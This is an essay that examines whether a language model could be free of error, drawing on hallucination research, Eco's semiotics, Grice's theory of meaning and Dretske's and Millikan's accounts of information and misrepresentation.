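# Whether a Language Model Could Be Free of Error: Truth, Falsehood and What Signs Can Do

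## What an error-free language model would be

A language model is a computer program that produces text by estimating which words are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on large language models, and all of them sometimes state falsehoods as fluently as they state facts. Engineers mostly treat these falsehoods as a defect and try to reduce them. Some philosophers and computer scientists think no engineering could remove them completely, and they give different reasons: the nature of signs, the limits of computation, and the limits of learning from examples. A model "free of error" could mean at least three things, and these arguments don't all apply to the same one, so it helps to separate the meanings before weighing the arguments.

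### From probabilities to "hallucinations"

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A sampling procedure picks one according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, write the probability of a whole text as the product of these steps:

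p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

Each w is a word (or token) and the bar means "given". Suppose the text so far is "The pharmacy is" and a model gives "open" a probability of 0.6, "closed" 0.3, and everything else the remaining 0.1. Sampling will yield "The pharmacy is open" about six times in ten, whether it is noon or midnight, unless something earlier in the text changes the probabilities.

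A language model gets its probabilities from training. In the first stage, pretraining, engineers adjust the model until these probabilities fit an enormous body of text. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) points out that this text has no labels marking statements as true or false. Later stages, called post-training, push the model towards answers that people rate as helpful and accurate. Truth therefore influences the model only through what people wrote (most sentences about the capital of France name Paris) and which answers they rewarded.

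A language model's errors are usually called "hallucinations", which OpenAI defines as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". In a preprint of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew the answer. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

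Researchers disagree on how to define hallucination, and some definitions have little to do with truth. *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (van Deemter, 2024) describes a program that turns database entries into sentences. Given an entry for a cheap Italian restaurant, the program writes that it is an affordable veggie Italian restaurant. If hallucination means output that doesn't follow from the input, "veggie" is a hallucination even if the restaurant really is vegetarian. For chatbots, van Deemter repeats a division into output that conflicts with the user's prompt, with the system's earlier output, or with the facts. The third kind is the one that matters for a question about error.

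The word "hallucination" is also a doubtful metaphor. Mácha (2026) objects in *Language Without Propositions* that it suggests a system that perceives the world, knows the truth, and has misperceived something on this occasion. "Error" is plainer, but it still needs a definition, which depends on distinguishing words from what people do with them.

### Sentences, propositions and assertions

Suppose Nora has run out of her medicine, and at three o'clock on a Saturday she asks her neighbour Tom whether the pharmacy on the corner is open. Tom answers, "The pharmacy is open."

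The sentence is the string of words. By itself it is neither true nor false, because it doesn't specify which pharmacy or what time. When Tom says it on the landing, he is saying that the pharmacy on the corner is open at three o'clock on that Saturday. What he says is a proposition, and propositions are what is true or false. A French neighbour could express the same proposition in different words, and Tom could repeat his sentence on Monday to express a different proposition.

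Tom also asserts the proposition, meaning that he puts it forward as true. He can say the same words without asserting them. For example, he might say, "If the pharmacy is open, I'll fetch your prescription," without telling Nora that the pharmacy is open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on assertion has a similar example about rain and umbrella sellers, in which someone who asserts the whole conditional leaves it open whether it is raining. The entry traces this idea to the American logician C. S. Peirce, who held that a proposition stays the same whether it is affirmed, denied, doubted, or put as a question.

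Suppose the pharmacy shut at noon. If Tom doesn't know this and tells Nora that it is open, he makes an error because he asserts something false, even though he does so in good faith. If he knows it has shut but wants her out of the building, the same words are a lie, because he asserts what he believes to be false. He would also be lying if he believed the pharmacy had shut but it had in fact stayed open late, even though what he told her would be true. Finally, Tom could know that the pharmacy has shut and tell Nora, truthfully, "I bought aspirin there this morning." If she concludes that it is still open, he has misled her without asserting anything false.

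Leaving something out can also mislead. Van Deemter gives the example of a weather forecast that omits a hurricane. Listeners infer that there won't be one, even if every sentence in the forecast is true.

Whether a chatbot asserts something depends on the setting, and in particular on whether its output stands as an answer to a factual question. A model that outputs "The pharmacy is open" in the middle of a short story has asserted nothing, even though the tokens and the sampling are the same as they would be in an answer to Nora. Some theorists would not call even the answer an assertion. *The notion of truth put to the test by artificial intelligence* (2025), an article that draws on Umberto Eco's work, defends the view that artificial statements are neither true nor false in the way human ones are. That may be right about what machines do, but Nora uses the answer, and if the pharmacy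 is shut she walks there for nothing, whether a person or a machine told her it was open. We can therefore count an error whenever the system offers a sentence as an answer and its content is false.

The concept of lying is harder to apply to language models, because a lie requires a belief, and whether models have beliefs is disputed. Mácha thinks a better comparison is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's bullshitter, who doesn't care whether what he says is true. But Mácha considers even this comparison too generous, because a bullshitter could start caring about truth, while a language model has no concept of it. Error doesn't require beliefs, concern for truth or a concept of truth, which is a good reason to frame the question in terms of error.

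### Three things the phrase could mean

"Error-free" might describe a truth-only language, in which nobody can form a false sentence. If Tom and Nora spoke one, Tom could not have said at three o'clock on that Saturday that the pharmacy was open. English is not like this, and neither is any model that produces ordinary English.

Or it might describe a speaker. A truth-only speaker has the false sentences available and never asserts them. This is what people usually want from a chatbot, and Kalai and colleagues have notation that makes it exact. They take the set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts, V, and errors, E. The model's error rate is the probability that a text it generates falls in E:

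err = p̂(E)

Here p̂ is the model's distribution over texts. In these terms, a truth-only speaker is a system with err = 0 when E contains the false answers.

An error-free language model need not be infallible or omniscient. It could have erred even if it never does, just as a driver who has never crashed could have crashed. Logicians call a system sound if it asserts only truths and complete if it asserts every truth in its domain. Being error-free requires only soundness, which a model can satisfy by saying "I don't know". OpenAI can therefore hold both that accuracy will never reach 100 per cent, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find, and that hallucinations are avoidable.

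In the most demanding sense, an error-free model is a speaker that never misleads its audience. Van Deemter borrows the courtroom formula and asks whether a text gives the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth. A truth-only speaker is committed to "nothing but the truth". "The whole truth" depends on what the listener needs and what she will infer from what the speaker leaves out. A speaker who never misleads must also be a truth-only speaker, because asserting a falsehood invites a false belief. But a truth-only speaker can still mislead, as the aspirin example shows. A truth-only language wouldn't prevent this, because Tom's remark about the aspirin is true and such a language could contain it.

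### The argument, and where it breaks

The argument for impossibility that starts from signs goes back to Umberto Eco, the Italian semiotician and novelist. In 1976, as Lorusso (2025) recalls in *The force of false and the weakness of truth*, he gave as his minimal definition of a sign "something which can be used to lie". Applied to language models, the thought becomes something like this:

1. A system that can represent truth can also represent falsehood.
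2. A language model represents truth.
3. So a language model can represent falsehood.
4. So a language model cannot be error-free.

Lines 1 and 2 are both open to dispute, but if we accept them for now, line 3 follows. Whether line 4 follows depends on which meaning "error-free" has there.

If it means that the model's language has no false sentences, line 4 follows because it repeats line 3, but chatbot builders already know that. If it means that the model is not a truth-only speaker, line 4 doesn't follow, because the step moves from stating a proposition to asserting it, and from what a system can do to what it will do. Tom has been able to use the words "The pharmacy is open" every evening of his life, and he may have used them in conditionals, jokes and questions long after closing time. This doesn't imply that he has ever asserted them when the pharmacy was shut, or that he ever will.

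Kalai and colleagues assume that E, the set of plausible false texts a model could produce, is not empty. This is roughly line 3. Line 4 requires p̂(E), the probability a model assigns to E, to be greater than zero for every possible model. That doesn't follow from line 3, because a model can assign zero probability to a set that has members.

(There is a technical wrinkle. Models normally turn raw scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which gives every token a probability above zero. If a system samples from that distribution as it stands, every false sentence has some chance of coming out, however tiny, and over enough samples one will. This does lead from "can" to "will", but only because of the sampling rule. A system can instead always take the most probable token, which engineers call setting the temperature to zero. Mácha warns that this makes the output rigid and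 works badly in practice, and the most probable token can of course belong to a falsehood. So dropping the randomness doesn't make a model truthful. It only disposes of one quick argument that no model could be.)

Line 3 may not even count against a model. A chess program has to represent losing moves in order to reject them, and a careful speaker presumably has to be able to consider "The pharmacy is open" and find it false. Mácha similarly argues that a system must be able to represent propositions, true or false, before it can avoid hallucinating, and that current models can't do this. He therefore rejects line 2 but still expects current models to err, because they don't represent truth. This is the reverse of the Eco-style argument, in which representing truth makes models liable to error.

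If line 4 means that a model will sometimes mislead, line 3 is beside the point, because true sentences are enough for that.

The slip from "can" to "will" is also common outside philosophy. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* attributes to OpenAI the view that language models will always hallucinate, but OpenAI's page on the research lists the claim that hallucinations are inevitable as a misconception.

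Getting from line 3 to the interesting version of line 4 therefore requires another premise, roughly that any language model that can state falsehoods will assert one for some input. Writers have supported this premise in about three ways.

Conceptual arguments appeal to what a language model is. Examples are Mácha's claim about missing propositions and the complaint in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* that nothing in the process checks whether the text is true. Such a premise, if true, applies to systems built in a certain way, and someone would still have to show that every language model must be built that way.

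The computational kind rests on theorems. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, reports one showing that for every computable model there is some computable standard of correct answers by which it errs. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) presents a different impossibility result, which locates the problem in the step where a model combines the information available to it. If results like these apply to real systems, they would establish line 4 without lines 1 to 3, whether or not Eco was right about signs.

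The statistical kind of argument is based on the limits of learning from finite data. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces errors on facts with little support in the training text, such as birthdays, even when that text contains no falsehoods. They apply this to models fresh from pretraining and deny that it holds for every system, since a system can decline to answer. Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, goes further and argues that no finite body of past experience guarantees correct answers about an unbounded future, so any system that generalises will sometimes generalise wrongly. He concedes that "I don't know" shouldn't simply count as a wrong answer, but replies that nobody wants a machine that gives it to every question outside its records. That reply concerns what makes a model useful and doesn't prove that a truth-only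 speaker is impossible.

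## Eco's argument that a sign which cannot lie cannot tell the truth

The argument from signs starts with the claim that whatever can represent truth can also represent falsehood. That claim goes back to about half a page in Umberto Eco's *A Theory of Semiotics* (1976), which lays the groundwork for a general study of signs. Eco wanted this study to cover all of culture, including objects, images and behaviour as well as words. He expected critics to find this too broad and to object that if a peanut is a sign, semiotics would have to cover peanut butter too. Eco accepts this, since for his purposes there is no substantial difference between peanuts and the word "peanuts", because people can use either as a sign.

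He then defines a sign as anything that people can take as standing in for something else. The something else doesn't have to exist, or to be anywhere in particular, while the sign stands in for it. He concludes that semiotics is "the discipline studying everything which can be used in order to lie". He adds, in a famous sentence, that if something can't be used to lie, it can't be used to tell the truth either, and in fact can't be used "to tell" at all.

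In this passage Eco uses lying to define a field of study. Lorusso reads him as using it to define a sign, but Eco defines a sign only as something that stands in for something else. The possibility of lying is supposed to follow from that definition, so we should check whether it does.

### From standing for something to being false

The steps are roughly these:

1. A sign stands for something else.
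2. That something else need not exist or be present.
3. So someone can produce the sign without it.
4. So whatever can be used to tell can be used to lie.

Line 4 is the famous sentence turned round: if everything that can tell can lie, then whatever can't lie can't tell.

Line 2 is convincing for words and other conventional signs. English speakers settle by convention what "pharmacy" stands for, and the convention survives the closure of every pharmacy in town. Eco calls such a convention a code, a rule that couples something present with something absent. Eco (1984), in *Semiotics and the Philosophy of Language*, invents a small code for finding books in a library. Four numbers give the room, the wall, the shelf and the book, so that 1.2.5.33 means the thirty-third book on the fifth shelf of the second wall of the first room. Anyone who knows the rule also understands 3000.15000.10000.4000,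 although no library has three thousand rooms with fifteen thousand walls each. (Smoke and other natural signs are a harder case, because it is less clear that they can occur without what they indicate.)

Line 1 is true by definition, but it is not enough for the argument. "Pharmacy" and "Tom" each stand for something, yet neither word is true or false by itself. Nor is the library address, which only picks out a place. A catalogue card that pairs a title with the address can be true or false, and it becomes false when somebody moves the book.

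A defender of Eco could answer that single words often tell people things. The label "peanut butter" on a jar, for example, is true or false. But that is because its place on the jar makes it a claim that *this jar* contains peanut butter. So the principle should cover only signs that, in their setting, express a claim. This restriction is awkward for a theory meant to include peanuts, but it doesn't affect the argument about language models, which produce whole sentences.

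The step to line 4 also needs repair, because a missing object doesn't make a statement false. Tom can truthfully tell Nora that the old pharmacy burned down, even though the pharmacy no longer exists. A statement is false when the state of affairs that the speaker says obtains does not. Anyone can form the English sentence "The pharmacy is open" whether or not the door is locked, so the sentence can be false.

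The argument doesn't show that anyone can lie with the sign, because lines 1 to 3 don't mention what a speaker believes. Eco probably didn't mean "lie" so strictly. His first chapter describes an engineer who monitors the water at a watergate with four electric bulbs, which light in pairs. Four of the pairs stand for conditions of the water, namely danger, alarm, safety and too little. In a note, Eco remarks that the code stays valid even if the machine "lies", whether by mistake or because an evil demon has interfered with it. A machine that signals something false by mistake isn't lying in the ordinary sense, so Eco is using the word for any false signal, and his principle is better stated as one about falsehood.

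The bulbs also show that "can" has only a weak sense in line 3. The code, which pairs bulbs with water levels, does not prevent the danger signal from appearing when the water is low. Whether this machine could ever light the wrong pair depends on its wiring. Even if an engineer built one so well that it never did, its signals could still be false in the only sense Eco's argument needs.

Lines 1 to 3 give a reason to think that signs can be false, but the argument also needs a reason why a sign that couldn't be false couldn't tell the truth. Eco gives no separate reason for this in the passage, though his chapter on information contains the material for one. The information in a signal depends on how many alternatives there are, and picking one out of n equally likely alternatives yields log₂ n bits. With four equally likely pairs of bulbs, each signal carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the machine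 showed the same pair at every water level, each signal would carry log₂ 1 = 0 bits, and the engineer would learn nothing about the water level by looking at the bulbs.

A signal gives the engineer information about the water only if it excludes some condition the water could have been in, and the signal would be false if the water were in that condition. This seems a good reason to accept Eco's principle for signs that inform people about the world. But a machine that always lit the right pair would still deliver two bits each time, so the principle counts against a language that can express only truths but doesn't rule out a speaker who never says anything false.

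### Why s-codes cannot lie

Eco later described systems with which nobody can lie, which he calls s-codes, short for codes considered as systems. An s-code is a set of elements that get their values only from their positions and their differences from one another. The bulbs at the watergate form one. If 1 means that a bulb is lit, then lighting the first two gives 1100 and lighting the last two gives 0011, and these combinations differ however anyone uses them. Eco says the system would work equally well with four fruits or the four musketeers in place of the bulbs. The water levels form a second s-code and the engineer's possible responses form a third, and none of the three is about the others.

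A code in the full sense is a rule that links one such system to another, for example by matching a particular pair of bulbs to a particular water level. Until someone supplies that rule, a combination of bulbs can be permitted or forbidden, but it can't be false because it doesn't stand for anything.

In the section headed "S-codes cannot lie", Eco uses arithmetic as his main example. Someone who says that 2 + 2 makes 5 has broken the rules of the system and is simply wrong. Eco says that a teacher who deliberately tells his pupils that it makes 5 is lying *about* arithmetic, using words or written symbols. People can also lie with the names of numbers by saying that there are three apples on the table when there are four. The number word then belongs to a language that mentions quantities of things, whereas the number three, as an element of the mathematical system, isn't about anything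 outside that system.

S-codes fit the 1976 principle because they can't be used to tell anything, and so can't be used to lie. This requires Eco to treat "2 + 2 = 4" as a tautological move within a system, though many people would call it a truth. Even if they are right, arithmetic isn't a language that can express only truths. The same symbols can form "2 + 2 = 5", and a pupil who gives that answer has made an error by any normal standard.

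Eco himself gives exceptions to the claim that s-codes can't lie. Some systems of rules, such as chivalry, govern behaviour that people are free to refuse. He calls these institutional codes. A man who doesn't normally help the oppressed can rescue someone in distress in order to pass for a Knight of the Holy Grail. Because he was free to ignore the rule, following it suggests that he accepts the other rules of chivalry. In another example, a man on the telephone to John says "Certainly, I'll do it" so that Charles, who is in the room, will think John has asked for something. He is relying on the rule that answers normally follow questions. Eco counts this as a way of lying, though on the definitions used here the man misleads Charles and needn't assert anything false.

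A system is unable to lie only while its elements point to nothing beyond each other. Even then, the elements can raise expectations. After 5, 10, 15, people expect 20, or 30 if they read the series as a sum, or 750 if they read it as a multiplication. Eco sees this as an elementary power of signifying, because one element leads the interpreter to another.

Language models also learn to predict the next element in pretraining, which raises the question of whether a model is only a very large s-code. Some of what Eco wrote in 1976 suggests that it is. He considers a typewriter that can produce 85 different signs, counting the blank space, and a page with 1,500 positions. There are 85¹⁵⁰⁰ possible pages, a number with 2,895 digits. English grammar acts as an s-code by making some sequences likely and practically excluding others. Information theory can measure such regularities, he says, but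 it can't explain how a code links expressions to what they mean.

Even if a model has learned only regularities of this sort, which is disputed, it doesn't follow that its output is unable to lie and so unable to tell anything, because readers connect the output to things outside the model. When Nora reads "The pharmacy is open", she reads it as English, and the conventions of English link those words to pharmacies and opening hours. Similarly, the watergate's bulbs taken alone are an s-code, but the engineer who looks at them has the rule that links them to the water, so for him they can be wrong.

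### Fake things, false sentences and dishonest speakers

Eco's interest moved away from the logical point. According to Lorusso, he treated the false first as the possibility of lying, then in the 1980s as deliberate forgery, and finally as fiction. Even in 1976 he wasn't offering a theory of which sentences are true. Lorusso quotes him comparing two sentences, one saying that Napoleon died on Saint Helena in 1821 and the other that Ulysses killed the suitors and regained his kingdom. He wrote that it is irrelevant to a theory of codes that the first is true and the second false. The relevant fact is that modern readers class the first as history and the second as legend, while classical Greeks had learned the second as history.

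Lorusso adds her own claim that truth is often weaker than falsehood. A forger can plan a story that is tidier than real events and confirms what its audience already believes. The *Protocols of the Elders of Zion* still has influence long after it was exposed as a fabrication. Her claim may well explain why people believe forgeries, but it concerns persuasion, and a system that asserted only truths could exist even if lies were more attractive. She also limits the claim to strategic forgeries, excluding mere errors, so it is hard to apply directly to a chatbot's mistakes about birthdays.

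Cerutti (2026), in *On Truth from a Semiotic Point of View*, distinguishes three uses of "true". People call objects true to mean that they are genuine, statements true to mean that things are as stated, and speakers true to mean that they are sincere. One use can apply without the others. For example, a genuine document issued by the proper authority can contain falsehoods, every statement in a forgery can be true, and a liar who has the facts wrong may say something true.

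Leone (2023), in *The Main Tasks of a Semiotics of Artificial Intelligence*, holds that AI is the predominant technology of fakery in the current era. Leone concentrates on adversarial networks, in which one program generates images or other material and a second tries to tell them from real examples. Their products can be fake in the sense that applies to objects. A chatbot's essay is also fake in this sense if a student hands it in as her own, even when every sentence in it is correct. So even if Leone is right about all such cases, that is no reason to think that a language model must state falsehoods.

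Cerutti connects Eco's remark about lying with the truth of speakers, who can choose whether to say what they believe. Eco's machine that lies by mistake counts against that reading, though the word "lie" invites it. The machine's bulbs can't be sincere or insincere, and their signal is false because the water isn't at the level the code assigns to the signal. This is truth as a property of signs, which Cerutti explains with a logician's schema that doesn't mention who or what produced the sentence: "p" is true if and only if p.

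### Whether a machine's statement can be false

Dario Compagno thinks the producer does matter. In *The notion of truth put to the test by artificial intelligence*, he argues that artificial statements aren't true or false in the way human ones are, because machines can't anchor themselves in reality through perception. He recommends "humility" towards AI systems, which he contrasts with the usual demand that they be explainable.

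The idea goes back to his abstract in a seminar programme, Compagno and Marsciani (2023), *Énonciation(s) et passions dans les territoires sémiotiques ouverts par l'Intelligence Artificielle*. He observed there that AI systems have only texts and images to go on, and that these seem to be enough for them. If the systems really write, perhaps language is only a play of expressions and truth only an agreement between words, as the most radical structuralists hoped. Or the systems may show where that hope fails. Eco also had doubts about structuralism on this point. In a 1999 passage that Cerutti quotes, he says that we need a naive concept of truth, the one that lets us call "It's raining today" true, and that he doesn't think structuralism contains it.

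Other semioticians are less willing to make human speech the standard. In *The myth of meaning*, Paolucci (2025) treats systems such as ChatGPT as machines that have language, and argues that they show the limits of theories of meaning built around human beings.

The best objection to Compagno comes from Eco's own account of codes. Eco says the source of a signal needn't be human, as long as it follows rules that the human receiver knows. Compagno could point out that the watergate machine is at least physically connected to the water, which is a kind of anchoring, while a language model has no such connection to the pharmacy. But suppose someone cuts the cable from the sensor and the bulbs stick at "danger" while the water is low. The signal is false even though the machine has lost its anchoring, so anchoring isn't necessary for falsehood.

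He might reply that the bulbs keep their meaning only because an engineer once connected them to the water. That is plausible, but English got its meanings in much the same way, from people who could see pharmacies, and a model answers in English. A better reply is that something has to settle which pharmacy and what time a sentence is about. A speaker who can see the street may do that by looking or pointing, but a model can't. If it prints "The pharmacy is open" with no context, perhaps it has said nothing true or false. When it answers Nora, though, her question has already specified the pharmacy and the time.

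How much of Compagno's view remains depends on what "in the way human ones are" means. It may mean only that a model can't go and look, and doesn't stand behind its answer as Tom does. That is a point about the speaker, and we can accept it and still count the model's errors. If it means that the answer is neither true nor false, then no language model has ever made an error and, by Eco's principle, none has ever told anyone anything true. Nora would then have learned nothing from a correct answer, even though she read it, walked to the corner and found the door open.

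## Signs that cannot be false, and what misrepresentation adds

Eco's principle would be wrong if people could learn truths from some sign that could never be false. Natural signs, such as smoke, tracks in the snow and the spots on a sick child's skin, are the obvious candidates. They don't depend on conventions, and they seem much more closely connected to fires, animals and diseases than the word "pharmacy" is to pharmacies.

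### Spots and bus bells

In *Meaning*, the philosopher Paul Grice (1957) compares two remarks. Someone who says "Those spots mean measles" can't add that the child doesn't have measles, because the remark entails that he does. But someone who says that three rings on a bus's bell mean the bus is full can add that it isn't full and that the conductor has made a mistake. Grice says the spots have natural meaning and the rings have nonnatural meaning.

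His other tests support the same division. We can put what the rings mean in quotation marks ("the bus is full"), but not what the spots mean. The conductor meant something by the rings, or should have, while nobody meant anything by the spots.

Grice then asks what it takes for a person to mean something. He imagines showing Mr X either a photograph of another man being too familiar with Mrs X or a drawing of the same scene. The photograph would make Mr X suspicious even if he came across it by accident. The drawing would do so only if he thought that whoever drew it wanted to inform him of something and wasn't just doodling. Grice therefore concludes that the drawing has nonnatural meaning but the photograph doesn't. To mean something in this sense is, roughly, to intend to produce a belief by getting the audience to recognise that intention. The difference also matters for truth, because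 a person can draw a scene that never took place.

A sign with natural meaning can't be wrong, but this comes from the way we use the verb "mean", so it helps a critic of Eco less than it seems to. If a child has a rash that looks like measles but is a reaction to a drug, we say that the spots didn't mean measles after all. Similarly, nobody can know that the pharmacy is open when it is shut, because we don't call a false belief knowledge, but this doesn't make anyone's beliefs about pharmacies infallible.

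People can also fake natural signs. Grice imagines leaving someone's handkerchief at the scene of a murder so that a detective will suspect its owner. He denies that the handkerchief means anything in the nonnatural sense, but a detective who takes it as a sign of the owner's guilt will form a false belief.

### Information that has to be true

The American philosopher Fred Dretske tried to say exactly how closely a natural sign must depend on what it indicates. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defines the information in a signal as follows:

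r carries the information that s is F if and only if P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1

Here r is the signal, s is the thing it concerns, F is a property, and k is what the receiver already knows. The signal must make it certain that s is F, and k alone must leave this uncertain.

Dretske has several reasons for insisting on a probability of 1. If 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry two pieces of information but not their conjunction, because each could have a probability of 0.91 while the probability of both was below 0.9. Small losses would also add up as information passed from one signal to another, so it could disappear along a chain even though no single link had lost it. And if someone draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, nobody knows from this alone that the ball is red, so it would be odd to say that anybody has that information.

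It follows that no signal can carry false information. Dretske says false information is not a kind of information, just as a decoy duck is not a kind of duck.

Tree rings show how demanding the definition is. Suppose trees of some species add exactly one ring every year. Then fifty rings on a stump carry the information that the tree was fifty years old when it was felled. But in some climates, a drought during the growing season can make a tree form two rings in one year. If this might have happened to the tree, the probability that it was fifty falls below 1, and the rings carry only the weaker information that its age lay within some range. A forester who counts fifty rings and says the tree was fifty may be wrong, because his conclusion goes beyond the information in the rings.

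A fuel gauge is one of Dretske's examples. While it works, its needle points to half only if there is petrol in the tank, so the reading carries the information that there is some left. Suppose the needle sticks at half, and the tank has petrol in it on 95 mornings out of 100. The needle would also point to half on the other five mornings, so looking at it leaves the probability at 0.95. The stuck gauge carries no information about the petrol, even on a morning when the tank is exactly half full. It doesn't carry false information on a morning when the tank is empty, either. Any driver would say the gauge was wrong that morning, but the definition doesn't let us call it wrong.

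Even a working gauge might stick tomorrow, so perhaps the probability is never quite 1 and no gauge ever carries information. Dretske replies that we always treat some conditions as fixed when we work out what an instrument indicates, such as that the spring is sound and that no prankster has interfered with it. He calls these assumptions channel conditions. He compares them to the standards by which we call a refrigerator empty, which ignore dust and molecules, and he admits that they are somewhat arbitrary or pragmatic. This seems a sensible way to use the word "information", but it means that natural signs are infallible only after we have set aside the circumstances in which they would fail.

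### Signals that animals cannot fake

Some animals produce signals they can't fake, which biologists call indices. A tiger marks its territory partly by stretching up against a tree and scratching the bark, and a rival that finds the mark can compare the mark's height with its own reach. A small tiger might benefit from leaving a higher mark, but it can't reach high enough to make one.

They contrast it with conventional signals, which an animal could produce whether or not the message was true. Beavers slap the water with their tails to warn each other of danger, but nothing about their bodies prevents them from doing this when there is no danger. Fork-tailed drongos, which are African birds, do give alarm calls when no predator is near, and then steal the food that meerkats abandon as they run for cover.

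In the 1960s the linguist Charles Hockett included this possibility in his list of "design features" for comparing human language with animal communication. He called it prevarication, meaning that messages can be false. He connected it with displacement, the ability to communicate about things that are far away or in the past or future. If every message were about what was in front of the audience, the audience would notice a false one immediately.

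Much like Eco, the anthropologist Roy Rappaport argued that lying is possible because conventional signs can occur without what they signify. He thought ritual partly makes up for this, because people in rituals often show things they could otherwise only claim. A host who gives away thirty pigs at a feast shows that he had thirty to give, though he could have claimed to own thirty without owning any.

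These displays and the tiger's mark are harder to fake than words, but they can still mislead. If the tiger stood on a log that later rolled away, the mark will be higher than the tiger could reach from the ground, and a rival will take it for a bigger tiger's. So the height of a mark carries information about size only if tigers normally scratch from the ground. This is a channel condition in Dretske's sense, and such conditions can fail.

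### Why a theory of meaning has to allow for error

To explain what is wrong with the stuck gauge, we need to understand how a sign can have false content. Philosophers call this misrepresentation, and most of them study it in minds, as false beliefs and illusions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), philosophers often hold that something can represent only if it can also misrepresent. The belief that today is sunny, for example, is true when the day is sunny and false when it isn't. A state of mind that was true whatever the weather wouldn't be an opinion about the weather.

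This is very close to Eco's principle, and it is surprisingly hard to satisfy. Suppose we say that a symbol in the mind means whatever causes it. Fodor's 1984 paper "Semantics, Wisconsin Style" gave the resulting difficulty its best-known form, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*. Philosophers call it the disjunction problem, and it goes roughly like this:

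1. A symbol means whatever causes it to occur.
2. Cows cause the symbol "cow" to occur in Nora's mind.
3. On dark nights, horses also cause it to occur.
4. So the symbol means *cow or horse on a dark night*.
5. So when Nora sees a horse on a dark night and thinks "cow", she is right.

Line 5 is absurd, and the problem extends beyond horses. Whatever Nora mistakes for a cow becomes part of what "cow" means, so she can never make a mistake.

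An obvious repair is to count only what causes the symbol in good conditions, such as daylight. But we can't define good conditions as those in which Nora recognises cows correctly, because that would assume the meaning we are trying to explain. Dretske's early answer, in the *Précis*, was that the period of learning settles the meaning. An adult shows a child birds and other animals and corrects her until she can pick out the birds. If she later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", she misrepresents it, because her symbol developed to carry information about birds. Fodor objected that we must also consider what would have caused the symbol during the lessons. If an aeroplane had passed overhead, it might well have caused "bird" too, and then it is unclear why the symbol didn't mean *bird or aeroplane* from the start.

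Fodor's own solution depends on an asymmetry. Horses on dark nights cause "cow" only because cows do, since Nora mistakes the horses for cows. If cows stopped causing the symbol, these horses would stop too, but cows would still cause it if the horses didn't. Fodor concludes that the symbol means *cow*.

### Errors and functions

Dretske came to rely on functions instead. In *Aspects of Cognitive Representation* (1984), he counts something as a representational system if its function is to indicate how things stand with something else. A fuel gauge qualifies because its function is to indicate how much petrol there is. The stuck gauge is wrong because it still has that function even when it fails to perform it. Edward Feser (2010), discussing Dretske's views, gives the example of a faulty doorbell. We still take its ringing to mean that someone has pressed the button, because that is what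 a doorbell is for.

But doorbells and gauges have functions because people gave them functions. A theory that hopes to explain minds in natural terms needs functions that don't depend on anyone's purposes. Many philosophers think that natural selection provides them. On their account, the function of a heart is to pump blood because pumping blood is what earlier hearts did that caused natural selection to favour them. A damaged heart that can't pump still has this function, just as the stuck gauge does. (On some versions learning can also create functions, which is why philosophers have tried to apply the idea to trained networks.)

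In his 1986 paper "Misrepresentation", Dretske looked for a case of natural error simple enough to test this, and chose ocean bacteria that need water without oxygen. They contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, which pull them towards magnetic north and so guide them down to the sediment on the ocean floor, where there is little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up into water with oxygen, which kills them. The magnetosomes seem to have misrepresented where the safe water was.

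Dretske noticed that we could also describe the magnetosomes' function as only indicating the direction of the local magnetic field. On this description nothing was in error, because the bar magnet really did change the local field and the magnetosomes followed it correctly. Giving the bacteria a second way to find safe water, such as sensitivity to light, wouldn't help, because the function might then be to indicate another disjunction, *magnetic north or reduced light*.

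Dretske's solution was that only creatures able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing can clearly misrepresent it. If there is no limit to the cues an animal could learn to use to detect food, then its inner state can't represent a fixed list of cues. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, animals seem to have some innate perceptions, and these can presumably be wrong too. Dretske later seems to have dropped learning as a general requirement for content.

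Ruth Millikan has a different answer, which doesn't require learning. In her view, every representation has a producer, which generates it, and a consumer, which responds to it. When a beaver slaps the water, it is the producer, and the beavers that dive for cover are the consumers. Millikan holds that the slap represents what had to be true on the past occasions when diving in response to a slap helped beavers survive, which is that there was danger at that place and time. A slap without danger is therefore false.

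The same test applies to the bacteria. Following the magnets helped their ancestors because it led them to water with little oxygen, and magnetic north did them no good in itself. On Millikan's theory, the magnetosomes therefore represent the direction of low-oxygen water, and the bar magnet does cause an error. The theory also doesn't require the signal ever to have been completely reliable. The signal must have matched the world often enough to benefit its consumers, which is a much weaker condition than Dretske's probability of 1.

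The main objection to functional accounts, according to PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content*, is that functions aren't determinate enough to give mental states determinate contents. The standard example is a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things. This behaviour helped its ancestors because those things were often food, so Millikan concludes that the state in the frog's brain represents food. But catching a fly didn't help a frog if the fly was infected or a crow was standing nearby. Her critics argue that the theory therefore implies that the state represents something like *uninfected food with no crow about*, which is much too specific.

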